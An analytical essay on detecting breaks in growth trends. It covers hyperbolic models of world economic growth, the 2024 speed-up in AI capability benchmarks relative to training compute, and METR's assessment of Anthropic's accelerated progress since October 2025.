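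Plotted against time, the growth column is nearly flat for a thousand years and then shows one speed-up after another. Plotted against population, the same six points lie on a straight line through the origin with a slope of 0.5 percentage points per billion. The process did not change at any of these dates. Unlike the earlier charts of cost and performance, this one has a growth rate on the vertical axis, so a straight upward line means that growth keeps accelerating.

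Some charts straighten the hyperbola by plotting against the time left before its end date, t*, instead. In the model, the doubling time is always half that remaining time. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) plotted the doubling time of the world economy against the number of years before 2020 and found an almost straight line for most of history. The blog chose 2020 arbitrarily, and Hanson used 2050. On a logarithmic scale, this choice strongly affects the spacing of the latest points, which matter for detecting a recent break. Plotting growth against population or output avoids this choice.

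### The break on the population axis

Kremer's data follow the line fairly well for about a thousand years. The table leaves out the periods when the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the wars of the early 1600s stopped growth.

| Period starting | Population | Growth per year | Percentage points per billion people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5000 BC | 0.005 billion | 0.03% | 6.7 |
| 1000 BC | 0.05 billion | 0.14% | 2.8 |
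| AD 1 | 0.17 billion | 0.06% | 0.33 |
| 1000 | 0.27 billion | 0.19% | 0.71 |
| 1500 | 0.43 billion | 0.25% | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 0.90 billion | 0.58% | 0.64 |
| 1900 | 1.63 billion | 0.83% | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3.02 billion | 2.02% | 0.67 |
| 1970 | 3.69 billion | 1.86% | 0.50 |
| 1980 | 4.45 billion | 1.81% | 0.41 |

Between 1000 and 1960, population grew elevenfold, while output growth per billion people stayed between about 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points in the periods shown. The early figures fit this pattern much less well, which is easy to miss on an ordinary chart because everything before 1500 falls within the first tenth of the horizontal axis.

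Kremer's line breaks after 1960, when population kept rising but its growth rate fell. With more than 7 billion people by about 2020, the line would put population growth above 3.5% a year. The actual rate was about 1%, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Because the growth rate now falls as population rises, rescaling the population axis would not remove the break.

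The evidence was weaker when Kremer wrote. He tested for a break at 1970 and found one when he weighted every period equally, but little sign of one when he gave longer periods more weight. The second test gave little weight to the last two decades, although their population figures were among the best in the series.

Kremer explained the slowdown with a fuller model, in which population takes time to respond to better technology. As technology improves faster, population falls behind and income per person rises. Above a certain income, people have fewer children. Worldwide fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. The break therefore came when the Malthusian assumption stopped holding, and it does not show that people had become worse at inventing things.

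### Roodman's random shocks

Roodman added random shocks to the smooth hyperbola. In simplified form,

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is a constant rate of depreciation. If B is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is positive, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, and Kremer's line corresponds to B = 1. As in a random walk, the effects of a plague or an early invention last, but here they also change later growth.

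Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If depreciation is negligible, doubling output then raises the growth rate by about 46%. In projections starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman reads this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, not as a literal forecast, since infinite output conflicts with physics. He also shows that output in a similar model can collapse instead if growth uses up natural resources.

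To see where the model fits badly, Roodman calculated each observation's percentile in the distribution predicted from the previous observation. If the model were right, these percentiles would vary randomly. Instead, they rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall with every observation from 1960 on. Growth was faster than predicted during the industrial revolution and has not accelerated as much as predicted since.

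Without shocks or depreciation, the growth rate is 1/(B × years left until the explosion), so an explosion in 2047 would require growth of roughly 1/(0.55 × 28) = 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Hanson's three-mode fit also overpredicts recent growth, implying that output should have grown 2.7-fold over those years. The actual increase was only about 2.3-fold, even if we continue the extra growth that DeLong added to his modern figures for better and more varied goods.

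The recent slowdown therefore appears with either horizontal axis. Roodman cannot rule out that steady growth is a temporary departure lasting a century or so, and considers AI the most plausible cause of a large new increase in output. The estimate of B falls to 0.43 when the data after 1950 are sampled every year instead of every ten years.

### Garfinkel's objection

Modern data are good enough to show the recent break clearly, but whether growth accelerated smoothly before that is much less certain. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the sources behind the early figures and found very little support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The better-founded archaeological data were at least weakly in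 tension with the hyperbola. Garfinkel concluded that a single transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

An error in one population estimate can make a slowdown look like an acceleration. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%. Roodman cites a historical database that gives an uncertainty of ±75% for that date.

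Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted this point in a reply to Garfinkel, but concluded that discarding the data from AD 1 to 1500 removes one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration without adding any for separate regimes. Three exponentials also need more adjustable numbers, and he argued that they fit the period after 1500 terribly. The argument about fit works against sharp regime changes, but less well against Hanson's version, in which the industrial transition takes more than four centuries. A transition that slow covers nearly all of the good data and is hard to distinguish from smooth acceleration.

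Roodman replied to Garfinkel that the important question is whether B is above 0, and that much of the critique tests only whether B equals 1. He also asked for an explicit model of the errors, because without one there is no clear sense in which one curve fits better than another. In his paper, Roodman had checked the effect of bad data by raising or lowering all the estimates, the oldest ones by a factor of 2.7, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This suggests that an error shared by all the estimates would not change B much. It does not answer Garfinkel's objection, because an error in the estimate for a single date can change the pattern within the premodern period.

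The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Roodman wrote that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and Garfinkel thought the most likely alternative to a hyperbola was irregular growth under a rough upper limit in each era. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. We find Garfinkel's case convincing for the period before 1500. A plot of growth against output should show steps if Hanson is right and a steady slope if Kremer is right, but the errors are so large that the early points could fit either pattern.

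### When output drives the input

Even perfect population data would not show that people caused the growth. While the Malthusian assumption holds, population is just another measure of technology, so a chart of growth against population is close to a chart of growth against past growth. Kremer made this problem explicit with a more general equation:

dA/dt = ρ·P^ψ·A^φ

The exponent ψ measures how strongly population affects invention, and φ how strongly existing technology does. The simple model has ψ = φ = 1. But if α is 2/3, setting ψ to 0 and φ to 4 produces exactly the same line of growth rate against population. Technology, A, then grows at a rate proportional to A³. Population is also proportional to A³, so the growth rate rises in proportion to population even though the number of people has no effect on invention.

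Kremer used the modern period to reject this alternative. With φ = 4, doubling the level of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight, and nothing like that happened in the twentieth century. He also showed that the slowdown does not require a break in the equation for invention. With ψ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5, the equation gives both the old proportional relation and a steady 2% yearly improvement in technology when population grows by 1%. He chose these values to produce both results, so the fit does not test the equation.

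Better evidence comes from places where population differed for reasons unrelated to technology, much as wartime demand helped to separate experience from time. Rising seas cut off several regions from one another around 10,000 BC. Kremer assumed that they started with similar technology and that larger regions had more people. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. If land area had no effect on technology, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, had died out by 1500.

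This supports an effect of population on technology, although there are only a few regions, and the larger ones may also have had more useful plants and animals. It does not confirm the size of the effect. To reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer needed a k of 0.0335 per billion, more than six times his regression estimate. Even then, the model's density for the Americas was less than a sixth of the estimated figure.

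When output drives the input, an analyst should therefore plot each half of the feedback loop separately. For world growth, that means plotting the rate of technological improvement against population, and population growth against income. The combined chart showed a change after 1960, but only the second plot would show that families had begun to respond differently to rising incomes.

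## The 2024 speed-up in AI capability measures

During 2024 the best AI models began to improve faster on most broad measures, while training compute kept growing at roughly its old rate. The capability scores cover only a few years, but they are more precise than early estimates of world population, which are so uncertain that they fit several histories of growth.

### The break on the time axis

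Epoch AI dates the break in ECI to April 2024, after which the best score rose 90% faster. It also finds a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Ho and colleagues ran their break detector on real scores as well as simulated ones. On the real scores, it placed a break in April 2024, when the yearly gain of the leading models rose from 0.352 capability units to 0.689. This 1.95-fold increase was just below their threshold of 2, so the detector did not report an acceleration. The matching April dates are weaker confirmation than two independent measures would provide, because ECI is a rescaled version of the same capability score.

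METR originally estimated that time horizon doubled every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its series in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

| Measure | Source | Faster from | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
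| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECI | Epoch AI | April 2024 | – | – | 1.9 |
| Capability score | Ho and colleagues | April 2024 | 0.352 a year | 0.689 a year | 1.95 |
| Time horizon | Epoch AI | October 2024 | – | – | 1.4 |
| Time horizon | Greenblatt | 2025 | Doubles in 210 days | Doubles in 135 days | 1.6 |
| Time horizon | *METR Time Horizons* | 2024 | 3× a year | 10× a year | 2.1 |

The ratios for time horizon compare logarithmic growth rates. They differ partly because the estimates cover different periods and editions of METR's data.

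April 2024 is a puzzling date for the speed-up because OpenAI did not release the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, until September. A later Epoch AI analysis found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Least-squares lines through the record-setting models rise by 14.2 points a year for reasoning models and 6.4 for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line is 4.7 points above the other at the release of o1-mini, so the two lines, extended backwards, meet 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A fit that forces its two segments to meet can therefore place the kink months before the release of the models that caused it.

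But growth in the scores also sped up earlier, among non-reasoning models. In the same table, the record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. Non-reasoning models then gained 10 points in less than 11 months. If the early scores are right, reasoning models cannot be the whole explanation. But those scores are uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and if its true score was 123 instead of 126.2, the record rose by 4.6 points in those 13 months.

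The slope before the break also depends heavily on the starting date. In the table behind the April 2024 estimate, the record rose by 7.8 points a year from Google's GLaM (December 2021) to GPT-4 Turbo, but by only 4.2 points a year if the period starts with GPT-3.5, three months after GLaM. Progress after the break is much better measured, so most of the uncertainty about the size of the acceleration comes from the earlier period.

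### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. It built the mathematics index from answers to individual questions, using

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and s is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting all the questions together puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

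The table lists the eight candidate curves, roughly from slowest to fastest growth. Here t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are adjustable numbers.

| Curve | Formula for the score |
| --- | --- |
| Single line | p + q·t |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Line with at most one break | Single or broken line, whichever has the better BIC |
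| Logarithmic acceleration | p + t·(q + r·ln t) |
| Quadratic | p + q·t + r·t² |
| Power law | p + q·(t + T)^n, with n above 1 |
| Exponential | p + q·e^(rt) |
| Hyperbola | p + q/(T − t) |

The expanding-window forecasts began with data up to January 2024 for time horizon, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. ECI, time horizon and mathematics showed strong evidence of acceleration. The reasoning split gave the best forecasts for these three. In it, reasoning models have a one-off jump and then a slope two to three times as steep. These conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

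Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. The choice matters for forecasting because the reasoning split implies steady progress from now on, whereas an exponential or a hyperbola implies that progress will keep speeding up. So far, the ECI record fits steady progress better. The ECI rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. However, this comparison depends on the starting point. Starting with o1, three months after o1-mini, lowers the first rate to 11.5.

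Epoch AI also chose the reasoning split in hindsight, after everyone knew that reasoning models had done well. No forecaster in early 2024 could have made that split.

WeirdML showed no acceleration: the single line fitted its scores best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and does not let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused recent reinforcement learning on these conditions. It also warns that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

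### METR's latest measurements

Time horizons became harder to measure as models improved. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded values of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that Opus 4.6 could do nearly all the tasks in METR's tests, that few of the tasks were long, and that METR had often guessed how long the long ones would take a person.

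Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding few months was real, but that doubt does not apply to the earlier speed-up. On these figures, time horizon doubled every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1 and every 3.7 months from o1 to GPT-5. Even if Opus 4.6's true time horizon was only 5 hours, the doubling time from o1 onwards would be 4.8 months.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), argues that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse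 on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with Epoch AI's warning that the trend may be specific to work with checkable answers.

### Training compute did not speed up

The growth rate of training compute has also had breaks. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* (2018) that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about twelvefold a year. Using a larger sample, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that the doubling time was about 20 months before 2010 and about 6 months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of very large models from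 late 2015. In the notation of the general formula, g rose from 0.18 to 0.60 around 2010. An acceleration in AI performance at that time could therefore have disappeared if plotted against compute.

Nothing comparable happened in 2024. That year, Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fivefold. These estimates put g between 0.60 and 0.70 on both sides of the break. The recent figures are less certain because companies disclose little about their newest training runs.

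If g was 0.70 throughout, the capability score of Ho and colleagues gained 0.50 units per tenfold increase in compute before April 2024 and 0.98 afterwards. The break is then just as sharp on the input axis as on the time axis. Their comparison of Llama models gives an average return on compute, b, of 0.39 units per tenfold increase, so compute growth contributed 0.27 units a year in both periods. Input-independent progress, c, accounts for the rest:

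before: 0.352 − 0.27 = 0.08 units a year

after: 0.689 − 0.27 = 0.42 units a year

With the lower return measured for Llama 3.1 alone, c rises from 0.16 to 0.50. At the average return, training compute would have had to grow about 37-fold a year to explain the break if b and c had not changed. These calculations use raw compute, since effective compute can hide the break because of how it is defined.

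Here c also includes any gain from longer reasoning at the time of use and any change in b.

### From compute growth to time horizons

If time horizon simply followed compute, it should not have sped up in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues make the most explicit argument that it does follow compute. They observe that in recent years both time horizon and the total compute that companies used for research and training grew at constant rates, and they derive their conclusion from this in five steps.

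1. Time horizon H depends only on effective training compute, A·C, where C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier. If 1% more training compute raises H by γ%, then growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, according to dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ. Here E is experimental compute, λ is the return on it, and a positive β makes further improvements harder to find as A rises.
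3. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This ratio is steady only when its top and bottom grow equally fast, so the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. At current growth rates, most of the adjustment takes months.
4. Training and experiments take constant shares of total compute, so C and E both grow at its rate, G. Therefore

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × G

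5. Since the growth of H and G were both constant in the data, γ must have been constant too, which makes H a power of effective compute.

If γ and λ/β stay the same, halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, the formula implies that time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. This fits their chart for OpenAI, where the two lines have nearly the same slope. However, the 0.95 estimate comes from work that also counted research labour.

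Because the second step leaves out labour, it rules out AI systems speeding up research on a fixed amount of compute.

Their test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families supports a constant γ over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. When they allowed γ to change with scale, it fell as compute rose, and the fit explained 97% of the variation instead of 95%. But all models within a family share the same algorithms, so the test provides no evidence about how experiments produce better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues point out that other theories with a constant γ would pass the test equally well.

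### What a compute slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues used their formula to forecast the effect of slower compute growth, taking OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 as an example. In that scenario, compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests.

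More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If growth halves two years from now, a milestone that was four years away will take six years, and one that was eight years away will take fourteen. The delays are longer if γ falls with scale, in which case even a one-week time horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two.

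But time horizon did not grow at a constant rate. Under the formula, the 40% acceleration in time horizon in October 2024 would require the exponential growth rate of compute to rise by 40%, from about 4.5-fold a year to 8-fold. The larger change in *METR Time Horizons* would require more than 20-fold growth a year. No estimate of training compute growth comes close to that. The OpenAI series is too short and approximate to rule out a modest change in late 2024, but a fivefold jump in the yearly multiple would be hard to miss.

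So γ or λ/β probably changed, or Whitfill and colleagues did not count the relevant compute. The fifth step also fails, because it infers a constant γ from constant growth in H. Comparisons of models within a family still separately support a constant γ.

The break also matters for their forecast. If a month is 167 working hours, GPT-5's three-hour horizon in August 2025 was 5.8 doublings short of one month. If the horizon doubles every seven months, models reach one month around the start of 2029, in line with the forecast's simple extrapolation. If it doubles every four months, they reach one month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. Slower compute growth could still cause long delays, but mainly for later milestones.

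### Whether the scores exaggerate the break

The way researchers build these scores could produce some of the acceleration. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them. The first models to succeed may then get scores that are too high, which would steepen the end of the trend.

METR's series combines estimates from different sets of tasks. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 of 33 models with its enlarged task set, leaving out several early ones, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 (METR, 2026). A chart that joins old estimates for early models to new estimates for recent ones could therefore show a change in slope because of the change in tasks. This risk seems limited, because most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, and Greenblatt's figures, which predate the change, also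 show the speed-up.

The measures are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a speed-up than agreement among independent measures would be. They cover many of the same models, and the capability score of Ho and colleagues explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon. Their formula converts a rise of 0.352 units a year in the score to a time-horizon doubling time of 6.4 months, and a rise of 0.689 units a year to 3.3 months. An error shared by all programming and mathematics benchmarks could affect every measure that shows a speed-up.

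Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* raises a broader objection, that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. It argues that 80% time horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

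A logistic curve fitted to these figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, slightly slower than METR's recent trend. But these horizons are much shorter than METR's, which had already reached 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February. Naam's objection is therefore stronger against the length of METR's time horizons than against their growth at 50% success. The curve is fitted to only two groups of tasks, and OpenAI's data begin too late to test for a break in 2024.

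### Reinforcement learning and inference

If the acceleration is real, the most plausible explanation is that developers started using their compute differently. Reinforcement learning had used only a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. They also let models use more compute when answering. Neither change would necessarily show up as faster growth in Whitfill and colleagues' compute series.

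*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, supports this explanation. They note that the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25% during 2025, and that such gains came largely without larger training runs. Greenblatt, by contrast, counts several runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, but he found no very large jump from them or from the expansion of reinforcement learning.

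OpenAI has since published the pretraining loss of its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and training after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The figures cover one company and a small set of test text, and differences in how models split text into tokens can distort the comparison.

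This explanation also fits the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, where models can make little use of extra attempts or tools. It fits less well with the faster gains of non-reasoning models after April 2024, unless those models also benefited from more reinforcement learning.

A shift in how developers divide their compute can raise growth only for a limited time. Suppose total compute grows fivefold a year, while compute for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows 50-fold a year. Its share reaches 10% after one year and would reach 100% after two. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of spending. ECI showed no such slowdown up to June 2026.

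### Two overlapping S-curves

The same history could also be the sum of two S-curves, each of which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. Gains from pretraining would have been levelling off after GPT-4, while gains from reasoning were about to speed up. Total progress would then look flat and then steep, much like the ECI record in 2023 and 2024. Extending the steep stretch would overestimate future progress, unless a third method took over in time.

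The steady rise since September 2024 is only weak evidence against this. A standard logistic S-curve stays within 20% of its maximum slope for about 44% of the time it takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its final height. The 21 months from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 could therefore be the nearly straight middle of an S-curve that takes four years to make that rise. Improvements in pretraining since GPT-5.3 make such a curve even harder to detect, because they could keep the total rising steadily after gains from reasoning had begun to fade.

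## Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025

The best ECI score across all companies has risen steadily since September 2024, but Anthropic's own models began to improve about twice as fast in October 2025. METR spent eleven weeks investigating why, with access to figures that AI companies almost never share, so this is the most complete recent example of a change in growth that someone found over calendar time and then checked against inputs.

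### What METR measured

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of its description of the data. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in several areas, the history of its algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

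The main outcome measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. Nobody outside the company knows exactly how the two differ. Some months before METR's assessment, Benjamin Todd guessed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AECI contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, and that ECI depends more on difficult mathematics.

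METR estimated that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that benchmark progress over the past year matched that from October 2023 to October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments that redraws METR's chart in several ways, puts the new slope at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old slope was about 15.

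Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and its staff disagreed about the figure. This range is wider than the statistical interval because benchmark scores can be precise and still misrepresent capability. METR notes that AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, which could exaggerate the acceleration, but also that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

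The estimate depends partly on the break date and the baseline. If METR picked October 2025 because the scores bend there, an interval that treats the date as known is too narrow, as it was for TasteVal. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20 points a year rather than 15, the same recent progress is a 1.45-fold acceleration.

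The last choice is which models to include. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because METR added newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Including them is reasonable for measuring how fast Anthropic's research is moving, since release dates also reflect safety testing and marketing. But every model then needs the same kind of date. Suppose the company gains 29 points between two models that finish training 14 months apart. If the first is dated by its release, two months after its training ended, and the second by the end of its training, the slope appears to be 29 points a year instead of 25.

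The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a "dramatic acceleration", and METR's interval includes 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates" the acceleration.

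### The compute check

In the general formula, y = a + b·x + c·t, a speed-up can come from faster input growth (g), a higher return on input (b) or faster input-independent progress (c). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It had Anthropic's own figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and it estimated how much compute, data and algorithms each contributed.

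The numbers behind that conclusion are not public, but a rough calculation shows that it is plausible. The study of Llama models by Ho and colleagues implies a b of about 8 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. Let us assume that an AECI point is about the same size and that Anthropic's compute had been growing fivefold a year, so that g was 0.70. To add 14 points a year through compute alone, g would have to rise to

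0.70 + 14/8 = 2.45

which means that training compute would grow almost 300-fold a year. If algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion to compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, g needs to rise only 1.9-fold. That still requires 21-fold growth a year, and nobody with access to the company's records could overlook it.

So the extra progress did not come from a higher g. Anthropic's scores must break about as sharply when plotted against training compute as they do against the date. That leaves a change in b or c, which could have very different causes. AI systems may have made researchers more productive. Anthropic may have hired more people, given them more compute for experiments, which Tadepalli emphasises, or moved training compute into uses with a higher return. A plot of performance against training compute would look the same in all these cases.

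### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers the figure very uncertain. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI added 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and everything else added 0.18. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing only 18% faster without AI than it was before October 2025.

METR made its estimate by first excluding training compute and then judging how much of the remaining speed-up came from AI. Its evidence included interviews, surveys, code output and headcounts. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. They expected autonomous work to matter more soon.

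Employees reported far larger effects in informal Slack polls. Those using the best internal model in October 2026 said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An earlier METR study had found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them.

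Merged code is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under several standard economic models, this increase implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. The argument depends on a line of code being as useful and as concise as before. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

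To compare these figures with METR's 80%, we need to convert researcher productivity into overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers work four times as fast would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.75. The speedup is much less than fourfold because progress also needs compute. A power law through that point has an exponent of 0.40 and also reproduces Todd's figure, in which a 1.6-fold increase in productivity speeds up progress by a factor of 1.2.

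| Estimate of researcher productivity | Factor | Implied pace of AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt, for Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's lower bound, from merged code | 2 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic staff, for Claude Mythos Preview | 4 | 1.75 |
| Anthropic staff, for Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic staff, for the best internal model | about 12 | 2.7 |

For AI alone to raise the pace to 1.72, as METR's 80% implies, researchers would have to be nearly four times as productive. That is a third of what employees reported in October, but more than twice Greenblatt's estimate from the spring. The 80% is therefore possible if the models have become much more useful since the spring, or if Greenblatt's estimate was too low, but these figures are not enough to establish it.

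The timing also makes it very unlikely that AI produced most of the 1.9-fold acceleration in October 2025. In February 2026, staff reported that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity at the median, which converts to only 1.3 times the old pace, even if their reports are accurate. METR accepts this and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. But a straight line from October 2025 onwards would require those causes to have coincidentally faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. The true path is more likely a curve. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

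### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted, and indicate which findings relied on the redacted material. The missing material includes the detailed description of the data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. One interviewed researcher favoured a specific explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted in the public version.

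Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap". This is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means the public can see the scores, which show that progress accelerated, without the inputs needed to explain why. METR warns that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. The redacted evidence itself had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full would probably not end the dispute.

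### One speed-up per company

After METR published, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The slope of the pooled ECI record roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Separating the companies shows that this was mainly because OpenAI sped up, and it then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. This is visible in ordinary ECI scores, without AECI or unreleased models.

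On this view, each company's rate of progress doubled once, rather than the whole industry's doubling twice to reach four times its original pace. Nobody thinks that coding agents caused OpenAI's doubling, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should not also be explained by the start of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year or more after OpenAI's.

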